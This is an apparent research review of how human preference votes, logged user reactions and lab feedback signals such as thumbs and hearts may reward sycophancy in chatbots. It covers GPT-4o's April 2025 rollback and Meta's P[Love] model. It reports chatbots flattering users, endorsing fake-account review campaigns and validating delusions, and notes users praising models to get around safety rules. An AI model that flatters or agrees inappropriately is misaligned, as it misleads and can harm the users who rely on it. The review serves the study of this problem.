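| Unsupported, user open | +13.8 | +9.3 | −2.0 |
| Invalid, user open | −3.5 | +6.7 | +4.1 |

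Arena voters wanted agreement with valid factual claims. They wanted agreement more when their message had made clear that they didn't want an argument. The only negative arena figure in the table is for invalid claims from open users. This means that people who asked whether they were making a mistake, and were making one, were slightly more likely to choose the answer that challenged them.

The figure for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, +23.4, is the most worrying. In one of the paper's moral examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months while the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems, and the tenant plans to open several accounts and destroy the landlord's ratings. A sycophantic reply tells the tenant to go ahead because this is only sharing what happened. A better reply sympathises but points out that an honest review is fair and a string of reviews from fake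 accounts is not. If voters favour sycophantic replies by more than 20 points in cases like this, training on their votes could do real harm.

That number may be imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every cell with more than 100 comparisons, and a cell near that minimum would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The true figure could then be anywhere from about +10 to +37, and the −3.5 could easily be zero or mildly positive. The larger cells are more precise.

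The labels are also coarser than they look, because a conversation's worst claim determines its validity label, while the conversation can have several subject labels. If someone gets a statistic wrong while complaining about their sister, the conversation could be counted under "invalid, moral or interpersonal" even if their view of the sister is reasonable.

Refusals may also explain part of the result. Movva and colleagues found that arena voters strongly dislike refusals, and the grader would presumably count a refusal to help with a nasty plan as a challenge. So some of the 23 points may come from people who wanted the task done and didn't care whether the chatbot approved. A model trained on those votes would still learn to challenge such users less.

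Stakes also matter, but their effect differs between datasets. In the arena, the margin rose from +7.8 for low-stakes conversations to +16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from +12.5 to +2.9. People who write about their own medical or money problems may want reassurance more than workers paid to invent such problems. The arena figure doesn't mean that voters reward dangerous advice, because high-stakes claims can be valid. For example, a chatbot should agree with a woman who takes her blood-pressure tablets even though she feels fine.

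### Wrong agreement and wrong correction

The yes-or-no flags are a stricter test because they exclude agreement that the user deserved. In the arena, only the preferred answer was flagged for inappropriate agreement in 10.9% of comparisons, and only the rejected answer in 8.8%, a gap of +2.0 points after rounding. The gap was +2.3 points in HH-RLHF and +0.1 in Community Alignment.

Voters reacted much more strongly to being wrongly contradicted than to being wrongly agreed with. Only the rejected arena answer was flagged for inappropriate pushback in 6.3% of comparisons, and only the preferred answer in 2.2%. An answer that wrongly challenged a valid claim therefore lost to one that didn't 74% of the time, while an answer that wrongly agreed beat one that didn't 55% of the time.

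Voters who care only about accuracy would also reject wrong corrections, so the 74% isn't evidence of vanity. It still affects what a model learns. Agreeing beats challenging about three times in four when the user is right and slightly more than half the time when the user is wrong. A model optimized only for votes would therefore agree in both cases, and would gain most from agreeing when it couldn't tell whether the user was right.

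In many comparisons, voters had no chance to reward a correction. On the arena and HH-RLHF pairs that all three graders assessed, the original grader flagged 42% of answers for inappropriate agreement but seldom flagged only one answer in a pair. This implies that in roughly a third of pairs, both answers failed to challenge something they should have. The true share is probably lower, because the original grader flags more answers than people do and more than the other two graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro (31%) and Claude (32%). When both answers fail in this way, the vote can't show whether the user would have accepted a correction.

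### Do the votes teach flattery?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the idea that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. The overall margins are small, ties are common, and many of the positive margins come from claims that deserved agreement. They argue more narrowly that preference data can reward sycophancy for particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions to annotators.

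The average supports them, since a gap of 2 points in inappropriate agreement is hard to reconcile with voters wanting flattery above all else. But their remark that the preference is often largest where agreement is appropriate fits the arena figures poorly. In the table above, the highest arena figure is for invalid moral claims, and the third highest is for contested moral claims, where a chatbot should usually present more than one side. Conversations with such claims have little influence on the average because only 18% of the study's arena conversations touched on morals or relationships, while 86% contained a factual claim.

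Arena voters do not seem to want agreement in every case, and they may even prefer to be told they are wrong when they ask openly whether they are. On quarrels and moral questions, the evidence suggests that they do prefer agreement, but it comes from fewer conversations and relies on labels that are harder to get right. A lab whose users mostly want help dealing with other people would therefore learn little from the overall margin.

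The study also stops at the votes, without training a model on them, so it can't show how much sycophancy a margin of this size would produce. The nearest evidence is a separate experiment in the same paper, which used AI judges instead of voters. (A third experiment, on giving models a profile of the user, concerns their behaviour after training.)

For the experiment with judges, the researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote grading instructions for each value without being asked about sycophancy, but some still encouraged it. The instructions for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on prompts from the arena and HH-RLHF, using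 instructions that stressed either a value or its opposite.

The two groups of models differed in how often they agreed inappropriately by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The effect of a slight bias in the reward can therefore build up during training. However, the researchers chose the values because they expected this effect, and values picked at random pushed the models in both directions, so the 3-point difference is not a forecast for a commercial chatbot.

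### Advice questions in preference datasets

Requests for personal advice often have no correct answer to compare the reply with. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures "social sycophancy", meaning protecting the user's self-image more than is warranted. GPT-4o checked replies for three behaviours: validation (expressing sympathy or telling users that their feelings make sense), indirectness (offering suggestions where a clear instruction was possible) and framing (accepting the assumptions behind the question). Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 83% to 88% of test examples, depending on the behaviour.

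They then compared preferred and rejected answers to advice questions from three preference datasets. The preferred answers were validating 38% of the time and the rejected ones 33%. For indirectness the figures were 58% and 54%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in framing was not. Each trait is scored yes or no, so these differences are margins of +5 points for validation and +4 for indirectness.

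The results are less informative about arena voters than they first appear, because the published averages combine questions from three sources and only about a quarter of the questions came from LMSYS, the group that ran the arena. The appendix lists 1,404 questions (the main text gives 1,445), of which 946 came from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS and 99 from the UltraFeedback dataset.

It isn't certain which LMSYS data supplied the pairs. Cheng and colleagues cite the LMSYS-Chat-1M paper, and *Social Sycophancy* (2025), the earlier version by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, names that dataset explicitly. But Zheng and colleagues list LMSYS-Chat-1M as having no human preferences, and without votes there is no preferred answer. Most likely, the pairs came from an arena release that includes votes, such as the 33,000 conversations from 2023, and the citation points to the wrong dataset.

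UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model, so they aren't evidence of what people like, but its 99 questions can't have moved the average much. PRISM's ratings come from people, but the comparisons for both datasets pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which probably makes the differences larger than they would be between two typical answers.

A preference for validation can also be harmless. The earlier version of the paper includes several replies to someone who hates winter and wants to know how to get through it. They all give similar tips about exercise and company, but only the preferred reply begins by acknowledging that the person hates winter. Few people would call that sycophancy. The validation measure counts such courtesies along with sympathy for people who are in the wrong, so it is a weaker indicator of harm than the inappropriate-agreement flag.

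Cheng and colleagues also applied their labels to 10,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Overall, preferred and rejected answers accepted the user's framing equally often, 55% of the time, because opposite preferences in the two halves of the dataset cancelled out almost exactly. In the half where workers chose the more helpful answer, 79% of preferred answers accepted the framing, compared with 60% of rejected ones. In the half where they chose the less harmful answer, the figures were 31% and 49%, probably because so many of the preferred answers were refusals.

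The helpful half more closely matches what an arena voter does. But its 19-point difference doesn't show a preference for sycophancy, because most questions rest on sound assumptions, and a chatbot that quibbles with them is unhelpful.

### A recruited panel

Arena visitors choose to be there, whereas Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports votes from a panel recruited from the general population of the United States and Britain. Each participant talks to two unnamed models about a subject they choose, rates them on four aspects, such as communication style and trust, and picks an overall winner. The results to June 2026 include 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from 23,707 people judging 51 models. Prolific sells researchers access to participants like these, so it benefits if their judgements look worth paying for.

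An AI model scored the conversations for traits including sycophancy, length and substance, which Prolific defines as how well the model achieved what the user wanted. A regression then estimated how each trait was linked with winning, first across all votes and then with a term for each model's strength, as in the arena's style control. The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1.33 means an answer's odds of winning are 33% higher for each standard deviation it scores above its rival on that trait.

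| Trait | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one that was a standard deviation more sycophantic would win 57% of the time on the pooled figure (1.33 / 2.33) and 53% on the within-model figure. An answer with a standard deviation more substance would win 56% of the time on the within-model figure. So these participants rewarded sycophancy, but they rewarded substance about twice as much.

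Prolific found almost no correlation between sycophancy and substance, and controlling for substance didn't change how much voters rewarded sycophancy, so they weren't simply choosing better answers that happened to be polite. Prolific describes the trait as ungrounded praise, which is closer to flattery than to agreement in general. It didn't divide the votes by whether the user's claims were valid, and outsiders can't either, because Prolific keeps the conversations private to stop labs from training on them.

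### How much of the effect comes from the models

Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled effect of sycophancy to differences between models. The calculation has to use logarithms. Odds ratios combine by multiplication, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that one part can be subtracted from the whole:

- Pooled effect: ln 1.33 = 0.285
- Within-model effect: ln 1.12 = 0.113
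- Difference between them: 0.285 − 0.113 = 0.172
- Share of the pooled effect: 0.172 / 0.285 = 60%

This share is fairly sensitive to rounding and chance. Elsewhere in the report, Prolific gives the within-model ratio as 1.13, which would make the share 57%. The confidence interval for that ratio is 1.10 to 1.15, which corresponds to shares from 67% down to 51%. The same calculation for substance gives 38%, so a larger part of that effect remains after the adjustment.

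The pooled effect is larger than the within-model effect, so the models that win more must also tend to be the more sycophantic ones. Prolific's explanation is that weak models happen to be sycophantic, but then sycophantic answers would lose more often across all votes, and the pooled effect would be smaller than the within-model effect. Prolific's explanation also fits less well with its finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, tended to be less sycophantic than their opponents yet ended up in the bottom half of the preference ranking.

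Prolific is also too quick to call the 60% an artefact, because some of the difference between 1.33 and 1.12 may be a real reward for flattery. If a model flatters people in every reply and they like it for that, the regression counts the benefit as part of the model's strength. But sycophantic answers may also be livelier or warmer than others from the same model, in which case even 1.12 is too high.

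Bhattacharjee and colleagues' arena margin has the same weakness, since the two answers usually come from different models and the margin isn't adjusted for the models' strength. If differences between models accounted for 60% of the effect there too, the margin of +8.6 would shrink to about +3.5. HH-RLHF gives some reason to think it would shrink less. Zheng and colleagues list a single model as the source of that dataset's answers, so differences between models should distort the result much less, and the more agreeable answer still won 59% of the time when the two differed in agreeableness. This evidence is only suggestive, because the people and prompts were different.

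Not every taste carries over from one group of people to another. Length has the largest weight of any style feature in the arena, but Prolific's participants slightly preferred shorter answers. They may have read more carefully because they had to rate several aspects of each model, or they may have tired of long answers over a whole conversation. By contrast, arena voters, Anthropic's crowdworkers and Prolific's panel all rewarded sycophancy. The preference for agreement nearly vanished only in Community Alignment.

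Flattery could also decide more votes even if people don't grow to like it more. Prolific found no tendency for newer models to be more sycophantic, but the share of its contests in which the longer or more flattering answer won despite being less effective has risen from 6.6% in mid-2025 to nearly 9% in 2026. Prolific's explanation is that the leading models have become more alike in substance, so more contests are close enough for a compliment to decide.

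## Approval and complaint inside logged conversations

Several research groups have tried to turn the implicit feedback in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, such as thanks and complaints, into ratings. These ratings would give outsiders a rough public equivalent of a lab's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### From a reply to a training example

A user who has left cooked rice on the counter overnight might ask a chatbot to confirm that reheating will make it safe. If the chatbot agrees, the user might reply "Perfect, thanks!" The chatbot's answer would still be wrong, because bacteria in the rice may have left a toxin that survives reheating.

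To extract feedback from a logged exchange, a researcher separates the conversation so far, the answer, and the user's next message, then has a language model classify that next message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) uses one positive category, for praise and thanks, and four negative ones: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, and asking for clarification. The researcher then applies the label to the preceding answer. If a user replies "Perfect, thanks!" to advice about reheating, for example, the advice counts as a good answer.

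The simplest way to use good answers is to fine-tune a model to imitate them. Here the model would learn to tell people that the rice is safe. The user was satisfied and the classifier labeled the message correctly, but the user could not have known that the answer was wrong. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result.

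Suppose the chatbot had correctly said to throw the rice away, and the user had replied, "Are you sure? My grandmother always did this." In their instructions to the classifier, Don-Yehiya and colleagues list "Are you sure?" as an example of asking for clarification, so the correct answer would get a negative label.

To turn a complaint into preference data, a researcher needs a second answer that is supposed to be better. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had GPT-4 summarise what the user seemed to want and write a new answer to suit. They then paired the new answer with the original and marked the original as worse. If GPT-4's summary was that the rice user wanted reassurance, the pair would teach a model to reassure. Shi and colleagues also told GPT-4 that the new answer should be safe. That instruction might be enough to prevent reassurance that leads to food poisoning,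 but it would do less to prevent reassurance about a bad business plan.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both the label and the second answer. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how likely it would have been to write each token of the original answer if it had known that message was coming:

A_i = log [ P(token i, knowing the next message) / P(token i, not knowing it) ]

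Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that they wanted only a yes or no. The extra words become less likely once the model has seen the complaint, so they get a negative A and the model learns to leave them out.

In the rice example, the outcome would depend on how the model handles objections. A model that tends to back down would assign a lower probability to "throw it away" after reading about the grandmother. Training could then teach it to back down before anyone objects.

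### How often people react

Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found feedback in 77 of them. They then had Mixtral, an open model, search the rest of the dataset, and it extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from about 334,000 conversations. Shi and colleagues counted reactions in WildChat. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and a study from Meta, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), did the same.

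| Study | What it counted | Negative | Positive | Negative per positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by hand | Pieces of feedback, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 92 | 9 | 10 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by Mixtral | Pieces of feedback, LMSYS-Chat-1M | – | – | about 15 |
| Shi and colleagues | Conversations with several turns, WildChat | 9.1% | 3.7% | 2.5 |
| Jin and colleagues | Messages after the first, WildChat | 36% | 1.7% | 21 |
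| Peng and colleagues | Messages after the first, WildChat | 17% | 1% | 17 |

The WildChat figures differ so much because the researchers define feedback differently. Jin and colleagues count any retry of a request as feedback if it adds information, while Peng and colleagues treat a message as neutral unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Shi and colleagues find relatively more satisfaction partly because they look for more signs of it, including jokes and personal details as well as thanks.

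Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, define feedback broadly, counting a request to label a chart's axis as a mild complaint about the chart. They labelled every message in 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. Shi and colleagues found feedback in only 12.8% of conversations from the same dataset.

Two schemes can give the same message opposite labels. If the rice user asked how long rice keeps in the fridge, Peng and colleagues would probably label the question positive, because they treat a relevant follow-up as a sign of engagement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues might label it negative, reasoning that the first answer should have covered it.

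The classifiers also make many mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 101 pieces of feedback in the conversations they read themselves. Mixtral marked 134 in the same conversations, and 58 of those were among the 101. It never confused praise with complaint, so its errors were mostly in deciding whether a message was feedback. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every message in a conversation, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were actually feedback, and it found 36% of all the feedback.

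Shi and colleagues did better with GPT-4o. Its agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to how well people agreed with each other.

Their list of signs comes from SPUR, an earlier method that used GPT-4 to identify signs of satisfaction in conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. Logged reactions therefore have some connection to explicit ratings. But a classifier could detect satisfaction in both settings even if different answers satisfied the two groups of users.

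### Silence, hard questions and the missing second answer

The last answer in a conversation has no reply to classify. Jin and colleagues found that 27% of the user messages they counted were first messages. Each conversation has one first message and one last answer, so about 27% of the answers got no reply. Some of those users had what they needed, and others had given up.

A user's inaction is just as ambiguous when researchers track actions instead of words. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a satisfied user who doesn't copy the answer.

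A change of subject is also hard to interpret. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that when the next message was unrelated to the answer, their method gave scores that were near zero or occasionally slightly positive. A user who gives up and asks about something else could therefore count slightly in the answer's favour. *Learning through Discernment* points out that even thanks can mislead, because people are sometimes polite when they give up.

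Complaints outnumber praise because a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanks gets them nothing, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention. This makes flattery by a model hard to detect, since a user who enjoys a compliment has little reason to say so. The only sign of its effect might be a complaint the user didn't make.

Peng and colleagues count follow-up questions as approval, which provides more positive examples. But this method would also record a lot of approval for a chatbot that kept people talking by flattering them.

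Complaints also depend on the task. People are more likely to complain about a long program than about a birthday poem, even if the program is better work. They also tend to continue conversations that are going badly. In Jin and colleagues' data, 83% of messages after the fifth turn were new attempts with feedback, so an answer may draw a complaint partly because it comes late in a difficult conversation.

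Agreement can seem to earn thanks just because both are more common in the same kinds of conversation. Suppose that users thank a chatbot for 3% of its answers about personal problems and 1% of its answers about code, whether or not it agrees with them. The chatbot gives 1,000 answers of each kind, and agrees with the user in half of the personal ones and a tenth of the coding ones. Users will thank it for 16 of the 600 answers that agree (2.7%) and 24 of the 1,400 that don't (1.7%).

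An Arena vote compares two answers to the same prompt, but a log contains only one answer, so any better answer that researchers write afterwards is a guess about what the user would have liked. Liu and colleagues tested this guess by having GPT-4o-mini replace answers that had drawn complaints in LMSYS-Chat-1M, once using the complaint and once using only the original request. A reward model scored the replacement informed by the complaint higher only 48% of the time, even when the complaint was included in its input.

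### How much the reactions add to training

All of these groups trained models on users' reactions, and most reported gains. But a model can also improve from training on more conversations or on answers from a stronger model, so the fairest comparison is with a control that had similar training without the users' feedback. The table gives one such comparison from each of three studies and two from Liu and colleagues.

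| Study and test | Before training | Control | With users' feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues: wins over the untrained model | – | 75% | 78% |
| Shi and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Jin and colleagues: simulated user ratings | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Liu and colleagues: MT-Bench (short questions) | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Liu and colleagues: WildBench (long questions) | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |

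The studies used different controls. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used random chats from the same dataset, Shi and colleagues used pairs that GPT-4 had ranked on its own, and the other two groups had a model write new answers without seeing what the user had said.

In the first three rows, most of the improvement came without any feedback from users. On WildBench, Vicuna-7B scored worse after training with the feedback than before training. Mistral-7B, the other model Liu and colleagues tested, scored 51.7 with the control and 31.8 with the feedback. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

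Some methods encourage answers that users praised and discourage answers they complained about, without rewriting them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gained a few more points this way. When Liu and colleagues used the same technique, Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and to 24.3 with data from WildChat.

The gains in Jin and colleagues' study also depended on a filter. They used a reward model to discard rewritten answers that scored below the originals, along with other low-quality examples. Training on users' reactions raised scores on their two groups of tests by 23.4 and 17.7 points with the filter, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. The filtered data therefore reflect the reward model's scoring as well as users' preferences, and if the reward model scored flattery highly, the filter would let it through.

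The method without labels also produced modest gains when Kleine Buening and colleagues tested it on two Qwen3 models. Training on the conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected because they contained feedback raised the larger model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised it to 50.7%. The smaller model gained 8.2 points on the same test but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' replies may reward evasive or misleading answers.

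None of the benchmarks in these studies tests for sycophancy. They mostly measure whether answers are correct, follow instructions or appeal to a judge, so a model could score higher while becoming more likely to agree with users.

### What the logs reveal about flattery

The labels in these datasets record whether a user was pleased, and sometimes why. They don't record whether the answer agreed with the user or whether the user was right, so nobody can calculate an agreeability margin from them.

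Assistants' behavior is much easier to measure than users' reactions to it. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), for example, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of its answers on moral reasoning, but only 1.3% of those on economics. For GPT-5.4, the figure on moral reasoning was 53.9%. These measurements can be made without any reaction from users, and they don't show whether anyone liked the praise.

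Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised the model to encourage it. The prompts behind praised answers were also the worst written in that dataset but the best written in WildChat, so praise in WildChat may more often be a response to good answers.

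Refusals are the only kind of resistance to users that researchers have studied closely in these logs. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 labelled reactions, after correcting about 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. On test questions where the model should prefer a refusal, it was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% when they left those cases uncorrected. Movva and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reversed 1,000 arena votes, so training on either logged reactions or arena votes can make a reward model penalise refusals.

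Liu and colleagues found that refusals were about equally common among answers that drew complaints, answers that drew praise and answers chosen at random. But refusals made up only about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. With 1,000 answers in each group, that is about 25 refusals or fewer, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

Logged chats seem somewhat less biased toward pleasing style than votes. Peng and colleagues' reward model scored 69.7% on a test in which the wrong answer has the more attractive length and formatting. The best of the eight conventional reward models they compared it with, all trained mainly on preference pairs, scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long answers that are wrong. The reward models were built on different base models, which may explain part of the gap.

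Jin and colleagues also used a language model to infer the tastes of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. By this estimate, 84.5% preferred serious, formal and professional answers, and only 4.9% preferred casual, friendly and humorous ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that everyone wants a friendly chatbot, though someone who asks for a formal cover letter may not mind how the chatbot itself talks.

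One study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), relates flattering messages to what users did next. It uses 391,562 messages collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' majority verdict 78% of the time on a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages had at least one sign of sycophancy. That category is broad and includes summarising what the user had just said, but 37.5% of the messages attributed great significance to the user or their ideas.

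Moore and colleagues then used a regression to predict how many messages remained in a conversation after each message, adjusting for that message's position. Conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They also went on longer after the chatbot attributed great significance to the user.

A lab could get this kind of evidence from its usage data, but it doesn't show that flattery kept people talking. A long conversation has more messages left at its halfway point than a short one, so the result may only mean that such messages are more common in long conversations. The chatbots may also have been following the users, since they were 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had done so. The 19 people were selected because something had gone wrong, so they may not have reacted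 as most users would.

Many reactions to flattery never reach a chat log. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. The compliments at the start of every answer irritated some people. Others tested the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas, compared its replies with those of rival chatbots, or wrote instructions telling it to stop. In a log, the bad idea would look sincere, and the comparison with a rival would not appear.

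Other people, including some who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted the affirmation. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the posts can't show how common either attitude is.

Existing data would allow a more direct study. Researchers could take WildChat messages that contain a claim, grade the answers as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, and compare how often users say thanks after deserved agreement, undeserved agreement and correction. They would need to compare conversations on similar subjects. Because thanks are rare, they would also need about 7,700 answers of each kind to distinguish a 1% rate of thanks from a 1.5% rate, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. WildChat probably contains that many.

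## What labs have reported about feedback from their own users

OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok) have each published some of what they learned from their own users. None of them separated users' ratings by whether the user was right, so their results are less direct evidence about sycophancy than those of the best arena study.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI improves ChatGPT's models by testing many small training changes separately, then combining the promising ones. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory, and more recent data. One change added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

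The company's reviews of the combined model then gave conflicting results. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the staff who test each model by talking to it thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to trust the users' response and launch the model.

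*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail about the A/B test. OpenAI tried a handful of versions on users, and the winner was known inside the company as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

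The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. What OpenAI saw by Sunday led it to change the model's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

A new reward signal can change a model's behaviour even if it is fairly weak, because it reduces the influence of the other signals. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer two points higher. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on thumbs, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. OpenAI didn't publish its reward weights, but it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

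OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have contributed to the problem. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so had probably amplified the shift. It also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found the cause: training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The reporters were writing six months later, when employees had had longer to investigate. However, neither they nor OpenAI mention training the same update again without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models, which would settle the question.

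The A/B test doesn't isolate users' taste for flattery either. HH differed from earlier versions in many ways, and its engineers had also been trying to improve its science and coding. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was flattering too. OpenAI called GG's responses more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries it was among the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described as "too sycophant-y and annoying". If GG was also the control in the A/B test, the test compared two flattering models.

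Users outside the test complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users, so they may have differed from the people in the test. People may also enjoy a compliment until they find out that everyone is getting the same one, which a small test would not reveal.

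In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But return visits, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, had also favoured HH. OpenAI had further reason to be wary of usage measures from a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but either way a lab can't assume that more use means users are better off.

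### Sycophancy in GPT-5

OpenAI used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic and scored the model's answers for sycophancy.

OpenAI then tested the result on a fixed set of messages chosen because they could draw out bad answers. The average sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions. The slower gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of the answers that real users received. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

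The reductions are similar, so the fixed test seems to have been a good guide to how the model would behave with real users. But OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary and gives them only as relative changes. A 69% reduction could be a fall from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. The company also doesn't explain what counted as sycophantic. If it used the same scoring method in training and in measurement, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to score well rather than becoming less sycophantic.

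These figures describe the chatbot's behaviour, and OpenAI published no matching figures on whether users liked the change. Most of what is known comes from journalists. Some users told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and wrote to staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

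This is weak evidence that users missed the flattery. Turley also cited pressure from competitors, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than sycophancy. Some people were clearly attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people, and some protested that its successor had a cold personality. GPT-4o was no longer the default, so the 0.1% leaves out anyone who mildly preferred it but didn't bother to select it.

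OpenAI kept using user signals with GPT-5. A router decides which model answers each message, and the company continuously trains it on signals that include which responses users prefer and when they switch models.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues give the most detailed public account of what happens when a lab trains on its users' reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on an answer by pressing and holding the message, then picking the emoji. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted which new users would stay. They compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were active between 8 and 14 days later, adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot that first day. A person who left hearts on one answer in ten had 8% higher odds of staying than a person who left none. The same difference in thumbs-up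 ratings was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. People who already like a product probably leave more hearts and stay longer, so these results don't show that answers that earn hearts keep people using the chatbot.

They then trained a reward model, called P[Love], to estimate the probability that an answer will get a heart. It is a modified version of Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's smaller language models, and its input is up to ten turns of the conversation, plus the user's latest message and the answer. It scored an answer that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. But the two answers came from different conversations. Hearts are most common in personal writing, recommendations and chats where people bond with the AI, so P[Love] could do well just by recognising those kinds of conversation.

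In a stricter test, Han and colleagues used the same 10,000 prompts for each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot and averaged P[Love]'s scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with how much each version had changed the rate of hearts in a live A/B test. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong even at the low end. A lab can apparently learn a good deal about how its users will react to a new model before any of them see it.

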